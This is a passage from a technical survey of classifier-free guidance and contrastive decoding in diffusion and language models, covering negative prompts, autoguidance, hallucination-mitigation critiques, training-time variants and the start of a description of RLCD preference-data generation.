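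The loss of variety follows from the factor p(c|z)^w. A photograph of a malamute from behind in fog is a valid picture of a malamute, but it could also be a husky, so a high weight makes such pictures rare and leaves mostly front-facing, textbook malamutes.

Strongly guided images also have oversaturated colours, because extrapolation can produce values outside the range the network saw in training and the formula doesn't limit them. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and for some pixel of the finished image the positive branch predicts 0.8 and the negative branch predicts 0.5. With w = 3, the combination is 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7, which is well above the maximum brightness in any real image.

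### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

Since every step points uphill on a tilted distribution, it is tempting to conclude that the finished images are draws from the tilted distribution of clean images. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that they aren't, with an example simple enough to solve exactly. An "image" is a single number. Over all images it is normally distributed around 0 with variance 2, and given the prompt it has variance 1. They worked out the variance of the guided output for two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't. Putting three weights into their formulas gives:

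| Guidance weight | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

Both samplers match the formula without guidance, but with guidance they produce less variety than it predicts. At a guidance weight of 7, the deterministic sampler produces almost no variety.

Guided samplers don't sample the tilted distribution because tilting and adding noise do not commute. A sampler would have to follow noisy versions of the tilted distribution, but guidance follows tilted versions of the noisy data, which are different distributions at most noise levels. In a second example, two well-separated clusters represent two prompts. Tilting changes almost nothing here because each cluster already identifies its prompt. A correct sampler would therefore return the chosen cluster almost unchanged, but both guided samplers miss its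 centre.

Bradley and Nakkiran also describe what guidance does. In the limit of very small steps, the DDPM version alternates between an ordinary denoising step with the prompt and a corrective step towards the tilted noisy distribution. The corrective step uses twice the nominal weight. The paper leaves open what guidance does in the deterministic version, which is more common.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, found its distribution. It is the tilted distribution multiplied by

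$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1+w)\int g(s)^2\,\big\lVert \nabla \log p_s(x_s \mid c) - \nabla \log p_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2 ds\Big),$$

where x_s is the path that led to the image and g(s) is the rate at which noise enters at time s. The squared term is the disagreement between the branches. An image becomes less likely if the two predictions diverged strongly on the way to it, and the penalty grows roughly with the square of the weight. This fits the one-number example, where the branches disagree more the further a value lies from 0, so the penalty trims the edges. The disagreement that guidance exploits at each step therefore also counts against the images that generate most of it.

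In the usual setup, the noise rate varies about a hundredfold over the run, so a constant guidance weight acts mostly on the noisiest steps. Jiang and Ma derived a weight that changes over time to even out this effect. Their weight reduced saturation at high guidance strengths on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Negative prompts

Users of Stable Diffusion discovered that they could fill the empty prompt with a description of what they did not want. The formula barely changes:

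$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z, c_+) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c_+) - \epsilon(z, c_-)].$$

The bracketed term now follows the log-odds between the two prompts. Guidance moves away from images in general when the negative prompt is empty, and from blurry images when the negative prompt is "blurry". Features that both prompts make equally likely do not affect the guidance.

Content shared by both prompts can still appear in the picture. As *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) stresses, a negative prompt recombines two predictions rather than subtracting words. In a failure reported in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), the positive prompt described a plate with a banana and cheese and added that no pink elephant could be seen, while the negative prompt was "A pink elephant". Stable Diffusion XL could still draw the elephant.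 Image models handle negation badly, so the positive branch was probably drawing one itself. If the elephant contributes the same amount e to both branches, the guided prediction contains (1 + w)e − we = e. The elephant cancels in the difference between the branches, but adding the positive branch back restores it at full strength.

Timing is another source of failure. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, recorded which parts of the image each word attended to over 30 steps of Stable Diffusion 2. When the prompt described a woman with "glasses", the word's attention settled on her face within the first four steps, but it took until the eighth when "glasses" was in the negative prompt. The two branches share only the noisy image, so the negative branch can't locate the glasses until the positive branch has drawn a face. Across ten prompt pairs,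 negative nouns had their strongest effect around step 5 and negative adjectives around step 10.

A negative prompt used only in the first steps can create the object it names. Ban and colleagues found cases in which the model drew no glasses by default, but did draw them after "glasses" had served as the negative prompt for the first three steps. They suggest that, while the image is still a featureless blur, the negative branch predicts a glasses-shaped pattern somewhere in it. Subtracting that pattern from a uniform background leaves a glasses-shaped mark, just as adding it would, and the positive branch then starts to build an object from the mark. A negative prompt that stays on keeps cancelling this, but if it is removed, the object develops, because successive noise predictions point in nearly the same direction (a similarity of up to 99.5%). In a test with five prompt pairs, the negative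 prompt did push the positive branch's prediction towards the object. The sample is small, but it supports the central step of the explanation.

Ban and colleagues therefore restricted the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15. This achieved about 85% of the removal rate of using it throughout, and the result stayed closer to the original picture in 83% of comparisons. Removal was unreliable with either schedule, and even the better one removed the object only 63% of the time, as judged by the vision model GPT-4V.

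*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) uses a harder test of 200 prompt pairs that each remove an essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's wheels. Ordinary guidance scored 0.30 out of 1 for leaving the part out. It does even worse in models compressed to run in eight steps or fewer. In a four-step example with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the trees turned garish. Guo and Du's alternative flips the sign of the negative prompt's contribution inside the network's attention layers. This strongly corrects regions that resemble the unwanted object and hardly corrects others. The method scored 0.42 with settings chosen for image quality and 0.55 with stronger ones.

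### Guiding with a worse copy

The implicit classifier doesn't explain why guidance improves the look of images as well as their fit to the prompt. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, attribute the better look to the branch without a prompt fitting the data less well. Training penalises a model heavily for missing any real image, so a model of limited size spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces malformed outliers. The branch without a prompt spreads its probability even more widely because it has to cover every class at once. One of their ImageNet models has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. The difference between the branches therefore points away from poorly learned regions as well as towards the prompt.

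*Autoguidance* isolates this effect. Both branches receive the same prompt, but the negative branch uses a smaller or less trained version of the model. Subtracting one branch from the other cancels the prompt's effect and leaves the direction from worse to better outputs.

Suppose the main model makes an error of size e and the worse model makes the same error k times as large. The guided prediction then has the error

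$$e + w(e - ke) = e\,[1 - w(k-1)],$$

which is zero when w = 1/(k − 1). An error equal in both branches (k = 1) stays exactly as it was, and one that only the main model makes (k = 0) grows by a factor of 1 + w. Guidance thus treats errors differently from a bare difference score. It repairs a flaw only if the negative branch has more of it.

An experiment by Karras and colleagues comes close to this arithmetic. They randomly switched off 5% of a good model's internal units, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. The negative branch was a copy with 10% switched off and an FID of 15.00. Guidance brought the damaged model's FID back to 2.55. If twice the damage means twice the error, the formula predicts a best weight of 1, and the best weight they found was 1.25. On undamaged models, this method, called autoguidance, set record FIDs of 1.01 and 1.25 on two versions of ImageNet without the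 usual loss of variety.

The method requires the two models to make the same kinds of errors. Models that differ in their random starting point or training order also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and guidance amplifies those differences too. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids a second model by running the main one twice, the second time with randomly chosen units switched off.

### Guidance in language models

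In 2023, Guillaume Sanchez and colleagues applied the formula to language models in *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Their version uses next-token log-probabilities in place of predicted noise, and its negative branch predicts each token from the text generated so far, without the prompt. They reported gains for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models in question answering, reasoning, code and translation, and judged the benefit comparable to doubling a model's size.

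Researchers soon replaced the missing prompt with an opposing instruction. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) ranked a model's responses with a reward model, then had a model such as GPT-4 write one instruction to encourage the best responses and another to encourage the worst. They chose tokens using only the difference between the model's predictions under the two instructions, without adding the positive branch back, and used a plausibility constraint to exclude unlikely tokens. The reward model's harmlessness score rose from −0.53 to −0.20 for the small model Phi-2 on one of two datasets, but barely changed for Llama-2-7B on the other, going from −0.55 to −0.56.

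Tests on newer reasoning models complicate the early optimism. Because an empty prompt suits language models poorly, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR" as a negative prompt with a weight of 0.5, either at every token or only where the model was uncertain about the next one. The table gives average scores over six tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and science, with one fixed threshold for uncertainty:

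| Model | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

Guidance at every token helps the weakest model, barely affects the middle two and harms the strongest. On the math competition AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance, 71.7% with guidance only at its confident tokens and 78.3% with guidance only at its uncertain ones. The gap between the branches apparently contains little worth amplifying when the model is already confident.

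Part of DeepSeek's gain came from breaking repetitive loops. The model fell into these loops on a science test when it always took the most probable token, and it scored 29%. Guidance raised the score to 52%, but any disturbance that broke the loops might have recovered some of those points. Selective guidance also improved the model from 54.2% to 62.9% on AIME with random sampling, so breaking loops doesn't explain all of the gain.

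*Masked diffusion language models* combine the two traditions. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) tested one of them, LLaDA-Instruct, on 13 kinds of task with a checkable requirement, such as including certain keywords, hitting a length or expressing a sentiment. Each kind had 200 prompts, and the guidance weight was 2. In every kind, some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some did worse with it, and some failed regardless, which an average success rate doesn't show.

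Zhou and colleagues then switched guidance off partway and let the model finish without it. For each prompt, they estimated the earliest point at which this was safe. Stopping there never lowered success by more than three percentage points on any of the 13 kinds of task, even though more than half the text was typically still blank at that point for keywords, length and sentiment. On sentiment, stopping early raised the success rate from 66.6% to 70.8%.

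They also derived a condition for when a guided step helps. Let δ be the gap between the branches' scores for a possible next state of the text, and let q be the chance that the unguided model, continuing from that state, eventually meets the requirement. For a small weight,

$$\text{change in expected success} \approx w \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q).$$

Guidance helps to the extent that the positive branch favours states from which success is likely. Any part of the gap that is unrelated to success has no average effect at this order, and any part that favours states where success is less likely makes results worse. Once every possible next state has about the same chance of success, no gap can help, however large.

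Results for speech also suggest that settings may not carry over from one field to another. In *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Zheng and Maleki (2025) tested a voice-cloning model with several refinements that had improved image generation, and none did better than plain guidance. A variant that emphasised the speaker's voice in later steps brought the clone closer to the original in English, but not in Mandarin with the same model.

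### From guidance to training

Guidance requires running the network twice at every step, and it affects the output only while it is switched on. Training can instead build the difference between the two runs into the weights.

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues did this for single attributes in *Concept Sliders*, published in 2023. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original model stays frozen. For a target such as "person", with "old person" and "young person" as opposing prompts, the adapted model learns to predict

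$$\epsilon(z, c_t) + \eta \sum_{p} \big[\epsilon(z, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(z, (c_-, p))\big],$$

where c_t is the target, η sets the strength and p runs through a list of attributes to preserve. An age slider, for instance, can list ethnic groups. Both prompts in a pair then name the same group, so a link in the model between age and ethnicity has less chance to enter the difference. After training, the user scales the adapter up or down to make a person look older or younger. The sliders changed the target attribute more than earlier editing methods did and disturbed the rest of the image less. The protection covers only what the designer thought to list. If the model associates age with glasses, and glasses are not on the list, the slider will probably add them.

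In reinforcement learning, the two conditions can be good behaviour and behaviour in general. Kevin Frans and colleagues developed this idea in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025). They start with a fixed record of states s and actions a and mark an action as good, o = 1, if its advantage is not negative. A diffusion model learns to generate actions both with this mark and without it, by ordinary supervised training. Guidance between the two then aims at the policy

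$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid s)\; p(o{=}1 \mid s, a)^{1+w},$$

where π̂ is the policy that produced the record. At w = 0 the model imitates only the good actions, and higher weights go further in the same direction.

Frans and colleagues prove that such a reweighting improves the policy whenever the second factor, f(A), never falls as the advantage A rises. The average advantage under the old policy is zero, so the average under the new policy is Cov(A, f(A)) divided by the old policy's average of f(A). This covariance cannot be negative when f(A) never falls as A rises, so the new policy is at least as good in every state. On standard tasks with recorded data, they found that higher weights generally improved performance. The proof applies to the tilted policy, which a guided sampler only approximates, and assumes that the advantages are correct.

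*DiffusionNFT* (2025), by Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues, trains an image generator on its own good and bad pictures. The model generates images, and an evaluator gives each a reward r between 0 and 1. The program then adds noise to the images again and trains on all of them, using a type of diffusion model that predicts a velocity v, the direction between noise and image, instead of the noise itself. The loss is

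$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2,$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta.$$

Here v_old is the prediction of the model that made the images, v_θ is that of the model in training, and β controls the size of the change. A good image pulls v_θ towards itself. A bad one pulls v⁻ towards itself, and because v_θ enters v⁻ with a minus sign, this pushes v_θ away. Minimising the loss gives

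$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{bad}}),$$

where α is the average reward of the images that could lie behind the current noisy one, and v_good and v_bad are the average directions of the good and bad images among them. This is a guidance step with a weight that adjusts itself. It is largest where good and bad outcomes are equally likely and disappears where the outcome is already certain.

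On GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, colours, numbers and positions, the method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO, a competing method based on GRPO, needed guidance and more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 is without guidance. Ordinary guidance raises it to about 0.63, so guidance alone would have supplied roughly half of the improvement. Training also removes the need for a negative prompt, but it still requires an evaluator. If the evaluator gives higher scores to saturated colours, they become part of the difference between good and bad images, and the model learns to produce them.

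## Contrastive decoding against a weaker or corrupted model

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a weaker language model from a stronger one, much as autoguidance did with image models two years later. They studied open-ended writing, such as continuing a news story. Always picking the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) soon leads to repetition, while sampling at random leads to text that drifts off topic. Small language models have both faults more severely than large ones, so text that is much more probable under a large model than under a small one should repeat and drift less.

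### A strong model minus a weak one

The positive branch is a strong model, such as OPT-13B with 13 billion parameters. The negative branch is the smallest model of the same family, here about a hundred times smaller. Each candidate token v gets the score

$$\log p_{\text{strong}}(v) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(v),$$

and the program searches for the continuation with the highest total. In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the strong model's favourite next words are those same names again. The correct year, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1. The weak model finds it far less likely still, so the difference selects it.

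Averages over Wikipedia passages show the same effect:

| Text | Log-probability per token | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Randomly sampled | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Human-written | −3.20 | 0.62 |

Raw likelihood ranks repetitive text far ahead and human writing last. The difference between the two models' scores reverses the order, though it hardly separates human writing from random samples. Human raters chose the method's output for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens.

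The weak model has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the strong model, but more of them. Autoguidance has the same requirement. If both models are identical, every difference between their scores is zero and the output is repetitive. A model that only counts three-word sequences is also a poor choice because it makes different kinds of mistakes. In summarization, where even a small model's most probable output is good, subtracting a small model gave worse summaries than searching for the most probable text.

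### The plausibility constraint

A weak model is right about most things, including grammar and spelling, and subtraction penalizes those too. It can also reward nonsense, because the difference ignores how small both probabilities are. Take three candidate tokens:

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| C | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 |

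Token C wins easily, although the strong model would write it once in a million attempts. Li and colleagues prevent this with a *plausibility constraint*, which admits a token only if

$$p_{\text{strong}}(v) \ge \alpha \max_{u} p_{\text{strong}}(u).$$

They set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to be considered. The cut-off here is 0.05, which removes C and leaves B with the highest score.

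Real vocabularies contain many tokens like C. In the Hawaii passage, "NetMessage" had the highest difference, 10.6, although the strong model gave it a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹. The constraint also keeps obvious continuations. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its difference is only 0.0006, so many bad tokens would outrank it without the constraint. Every other token has less than a tenth of its probability, so the constraint leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

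In open-ended writing, the method needs both the constraint and the contrast to produce text that resembles human writing. Removing the constraint lowered GPT-2 XL's score from 0.92 to 0.01 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones. Removing the contrast leaves a search that is close to greedy decoding, because the constraint never removes the most probable token. With OPT-13B on three kinds of text, greedy decoding scored between 0.05 and 0.30, while the full method scored 0.91 to 0.94.

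At most positions, however, the two branches differ little. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, measured the difference at the token that contrastive decoding would choose, and its absolute value was below 1 at 81% of positions. They wanted to speed up the method with a small, fast model that predicts upcoming tokens for the large models to check. One version approximated each branch separately and combined the approximations. The combination was closer to the true contrastive prediction than the approximated strong branch alone at only 32% to 40% of positions, because the formula also multiplies the approximation errors.

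### One model, two inputs

Li and colleagues point out that one model can serve as both the positive and negative branches if the negative branch receives less of the prompt. That branch then predicts mostly from general language patterns, so the difference between the two branches' predictions isolates what the prompt adds.

Researchers soon applied this to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images. These models often describe objects that are not in the picture, an error known as *object hallucination*. For example, a model may mention a fork because the photo shows a dinner table, and forks and dinner tables often occur together in its training data. To cancel guesses made from habit alone, the program runs the model a second time with an input that is supposed to leave it little else to go on. There are three well-known versions:

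- *Visual contrastive decoding* (VCD) adds noise to the image.
- *Instruction contrastive decoding* (ICD) leaves the image alone and puts a misleading instruction before the question.
- *Self-introspective decoding* (SID) changes neither, but after the model's early layers it discards all except the least informative parts of the image.

All three apply the guidance formula to the logits, together with the plausibility constraint. At the usual weight of 1, they subtract the corrupted run's logits from twice the clean run's.

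Suppose a model is asked whether a photo shows a fork, and the photo has none. Habit adds 2 to the log-odds of "Yes" and the visual evidence subtracts 1.5, so the total is 0.5 and the model wrongly answers "Yes". If noise removes the evidence in the second run, that run gives 2, and the formula yields 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, which is a correct "No". The habit still contributes 2, because guidance always preserves content shared by both runs, while the contribution of the visual evidence doubles to −3.

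This correction requires the corrupted run to lean towards "Yes" and to have lost the evidence. Later tests found problems with both assumptions.

### A shift towards "Yes"

Most of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" to which exactly half the correct answers are "Yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, looked at how often the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave each answer under greedy decoding. The table compares two of the benchmark's subsets, in percent:

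| Input | COCO random: accuracy | "Yes" answers | GQA adversarial: accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy image | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

The noisy image makes the model answer "No" more often, presumably because less of the image is visible. It does not make the model hallucinate more objects. Subtracting the noisy-image branch therefore pushes answers towards "Yes". Accuracy rises on the COCO subset, where the model answered "Yes" too rarely, and falls on the GQA subset, where it already answered "Yes" too often.

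To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the COCO subset, the two methods scored 87.6% and 89.6%, against 88.6% for VCD. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, both beat VCD.

Another part of the published gains came from using plain sampling as the baseline. When asked whether a photo showed a cell phone, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always returns "No", but sampling sometimes returns "Yes". The plausibility constraint sets a cut-off of 9.12%, which removes "Yes", so sampling also always returns "No". The gains reported over plain sampling therefore include an improvement that doesn't require contrast.

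Yin and colleagues measured this on GQA with three models by applying the constraint without the contrast. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Averaged over nine comparisons, the constraint alone added 1.4 points of accuracy, more than ICD (0.9) or SID (1.2) but less than VCD (2.0). VCD's extra 0.6 points are of little practical use, because on the adversarial subset LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 76.4% when sampling with VCD and 80.9% with ordinary greedy decoding.

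### Does the correction depend on the error?

A method that suppresses hallucinations should affect hallucinated answers differently from correct ones. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and kept the "Yes" answers. In the VCD run, 3,453 of these were correct and 257 were hallucinations. For each answer, they computed how far the contrast pushes the log-odds towards "Yes" or "No".

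Their selectivity score (AUC) is the chance that a random hallucination gets a stronger push towards "No" than a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 means that the push is unrelated to hallucination. In the table, positive pushes go towards "Yes". The last column shows how well a simple classifier could tell from the corrupted run's activations whether the object was in the photo, again with 0.5 as chance:

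| Method | Selectivity | Push on hallucinations | Push on correct answers | Object information in corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 0.777 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.940 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 0.799 |

VCD separates hallucinations from correct answers no better than chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". ICD pushes in the right direction but far too weakly, since the median answer is 3.16 away from the boundary between "Yes" and "No". SID separates the two groups somewhat because it pushes correct answers harder, but hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in its push. The test was sensitive enough to find a real effect, since an artificial correction designed to target hallucinations scored 0.88.

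The last column suggests a reason. As in the earlier error model, correct information that both runs share cancels along with the bad habits. ICD doesn't alter the image, so both runs contain nearly the same evidence about which objects are there. In the fork example, if both runs keep the full −1.5, both score 0.5, so the difference is zero and the wrong "Yes" remains. This only partly explains the VCD result. Noise destroys some of the object information, so some of that information should remain after the subtraction, but the general push towards "Yes" outweighs it.

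Bendre and colleagues then replaced each method's varying push with one constant for all questions. Greedy decoding scored 85.5% and VCD 85.0%. Replacing VCD's individual pushes with their average raised accuracy to 86.5%, and the best constant reached 86.9%. They picked the best constant on the same questions, which inflates its score but not the score for VCD's average. A constant contains no information about any particular photo, so VCD's individual adjustments lowered accuracy here.

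They also had three models describe 500 photos. The next table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture:

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

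Keeping the constraint but dropping the contrast reduced hallucinations in five of six comparisons, and greedy decoding was best throughout. On LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues also replaced the differences with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. The hallucination rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for VCD and from 51.8% to 51.5% for SID, confirming that VCD's real differences did more harm than random ones. The noise used for VCD was small (standard deviation 0.38), so the VCD result is close to a second test of the constraint alone.

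SID on LLaVA is the exception in the table, as it beat the constraint alone. It was also the only clear case where the contrast worked as intended. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, it raised 59% of the words for objects in the photo and lowered 61% of the words for absent ones. Most other combinations moved both kinds of word in the same direction. A corrupted branch can therefore provide some of the right signal, though in this case greedy decoding still gave better captions. The selectivity and noise tests cover only one fairly old model, so newer ones may behave differently.

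### Audio models and the words "Hmm" and "Sorry"

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains in models that answer multiple-choice questions about sound. The baseline already used greedy decoding, and the most successful method, which removes the audio in the negative branch, did not use the plausibility constraint. The gains therefore can't come from turning sampling into greedy decoding. On SAKURA, a test of recognizing animals, emotions, gender and language, this method raised Qwen2.5-Omni from 69.6% to 82.7%. The other two models improved by only 1.1 and 2.6 points, and both got slightly worse on another benchmark.

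To find out why, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into four types. The second column below shows how many of Qwen's errors contrastive decoding corrected, averaged over the removal of the audio and a version that adds noise to it. The last two columns are for removal only and depend on whether the contrast changed the first token of the reply. All figures are percentages:

| Error | Corrected | First token changed | First token unchanged |
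|---|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no audio | 41.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Guesses or refuses to answer | 34.2 | 43.3 | 22.5 |
| Wrong answer with reasons | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Wrong answer without reasons | 19.1 | 24.6 | 14.1 |

Without audio, the model tends to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting the no-audio branch suppresses these openings, which makes the reply more likely to contain an answer. Flawed reasoning usually starts with an ordinary word, so changing the opening doesn't fix it. This also explains why the other two models gained little. In one, 80.5% of errors were wrong answers with reasons, and in the other, 99.5% were wrong answers without reasons. All three models kept between 91% and 94% of their correct answers.

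These are real improvements over a fair baseline, but they may not mean the models hear the audio better. Contrastive decoding corrected 71% of Qwen's false "no audio" replies to questions about a speaker's gender, but guessing male or female at random would be right about half the time. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry", similar to Bendre and colleagues' constant, might achieve much of the same effect, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

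### Earlier and later passes of a looped model

A *looped* language model passes its activations through the same layers many times before predicting a token. Engineers can read off a prediction after any pass, so the model supplies its own weaker branch at almost no cost. Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, subtract a fraction of an early pass's log-probabilities from those of the last pass:

$$\log p_{\text{last}}(v) - \lambda \log p_{\text{early}}(v),$$

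with λ between 0.1 and 0.3 and the plausibility constraint at 0.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-pass model Huginn improved from 33.2% with greedy decoding to 36.6%, and the four-pass model Ouro from 78.7% to 81.1%.

Their noise control corrupts the final activations and uses the result as the negative branch. On GSM8K it scored 33.4% with Huginn and 77.0% with Ouro, so an arbitrary bad branch is not enough on this test. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Yu and colleagues tuned their own method for each benchmark but ran the noise version with one setting. They also report results for their method with one setting per model. With Huginn, it mostly keeps its advantage over noise, scoring 36.4% on GSM8K. With Ouro, it still beats noise on GSM8K at 79.8%, but on the programming test HumanEval it scores 71.3%, against 72.0% for noise and 69.5% for greedy decoding.

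Most of the benefit comes from the tenth or so of tokens on which the model becomes confident early and then grows less confident. Applying the contrast only to these tokens improved Huginn's score by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 when it was applied to every token. If an early pass is too confident in a wrong token, subtracting that pass's predictions gives other candidates a better chance.

The same subtraction can also reinforce errors, because it exaggerates any change between the early pass and the last one, including when the model revises a correct prediction into a wrong one. To see how common bad revisions are, Yu and colleagues looked for positions where the final top-ranked token had lost first place at some point during the second half of the passes, which happened 2% to 3% of the time. They replaced these tokens with the strongest earlier alternative and let the model continue.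 This fixed 9.9% of the incorrect solutions but broke 23.9% of the correct ones. Late revisions thus help more often than they hurt, so relying on the last pass is justified on average.

The method can also fail when both passes prefer the same token. In computing 43 × 3 = 129, both preferred the digit 2 after the 1, but the early pass was slightly more confident. The subtraction penalized the 2 enough that a comma scored higher, and the answer became 1,293. The plausibility constraint evidently did not exclude the comma. On GSM8K, the method corrected about three answers for every two it made wrong.

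### Writing training data with a contrast

Contrastive decoding can also generate training text for another model. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a chat model as the positive branch and the same model before its chat training as the negative branch. Methods that treat such a gap as an implicit reward use the same two models. Both branches share the knowledge from the original training, so the difference should mainly reflect the ability to follow instructions, which chat training added. The method is designed to cancel the shared knowledge, even though this cancellation was a flaw in image description.

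Ichinose and colleagues generated responses to about 250,000 instructions with three teacher models and trained three student models on each set. Students trained on contrastive responses had the highest win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval in all nine teacher-student combinations, ahead of students trained on the teachers' ordinary responses or on the best of five responses as chosen by a judge model. On WildBench, which uses real conversations, they scored highest in eight combinations. With Gemma-3-27B as teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as student, for example, the WildBench score rose from 48.3 to 54.1. On MT-Bench they scored highest in only four, even though the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the constraint's threshold.

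Several controls make the gain more credible. A judge model rated the contrastive responses about as good as the ordinary ones, so they don't seem to work simply by being better answers. The advantage over other public datasets remained after the removal of training instructions that resembled test questions. Ichinose and colleagues also compared how training changed the weights. If chat training changed a teacher's weights by Δθ, a first-order approximation gives

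$$\log p_{\text{chat}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(v),$$

so the contrast favours tokens that would push a student's weights in the same direction. For the model Olmo 3, the cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.149 with contrastive responses and 0.132 with ordinary ones. That is a small increase, but in the predicted direction.

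The main comparisons don't test the plausibility constraint without the contrast, the control that mattered most for images. The ordinary responses were sampled at full randomness with no tokens excluded, while the constraint excluded unlikely tokens from the contrastive ones. Some of the benefit could therefore come from that exclusion rather than from the contrast. However, Qwen3-8B's contrastive responses produced better students than the baselines did at every threshold from 0.1 down to 0.001, and a threshold of 0.001 removes so little that the constraint alone probably can't explain the gain.

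## Preference data generated from opposing prompts

Contrastive decoding subtracts one prediction from another at every token. Opposing prompts can also be used earlier, to generate complete responses that another model learns from. The best-known method of this kind is RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation).

### How RLCD works

Yang and colleagues started with LLaMA, a 2023 language model from Meta that had no training as an assistant. They wanted to make it more harmless, more helpful or better at outlining stories without collecting human ratings. For harmlessness, they proceeded as follows:

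1. Take a conversation that ends with a user's message. They used about 40,000, drawn from public data by the AI company Anthropic.
2. Make two prompts from it by inserting a short description before the assistant's reply, such as "(thoughtful response)" in one and "(thoughtless response)" in the other. They wrote 16 such pairs, and the program picks one at random.
3. Generate one response under each prompt.
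4. Mark the response from the positive prompt as chosen, without judging either response.
5. Train a preference model, which gives each response a score, to score chosen responses above rejected ones.
6. Use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty.

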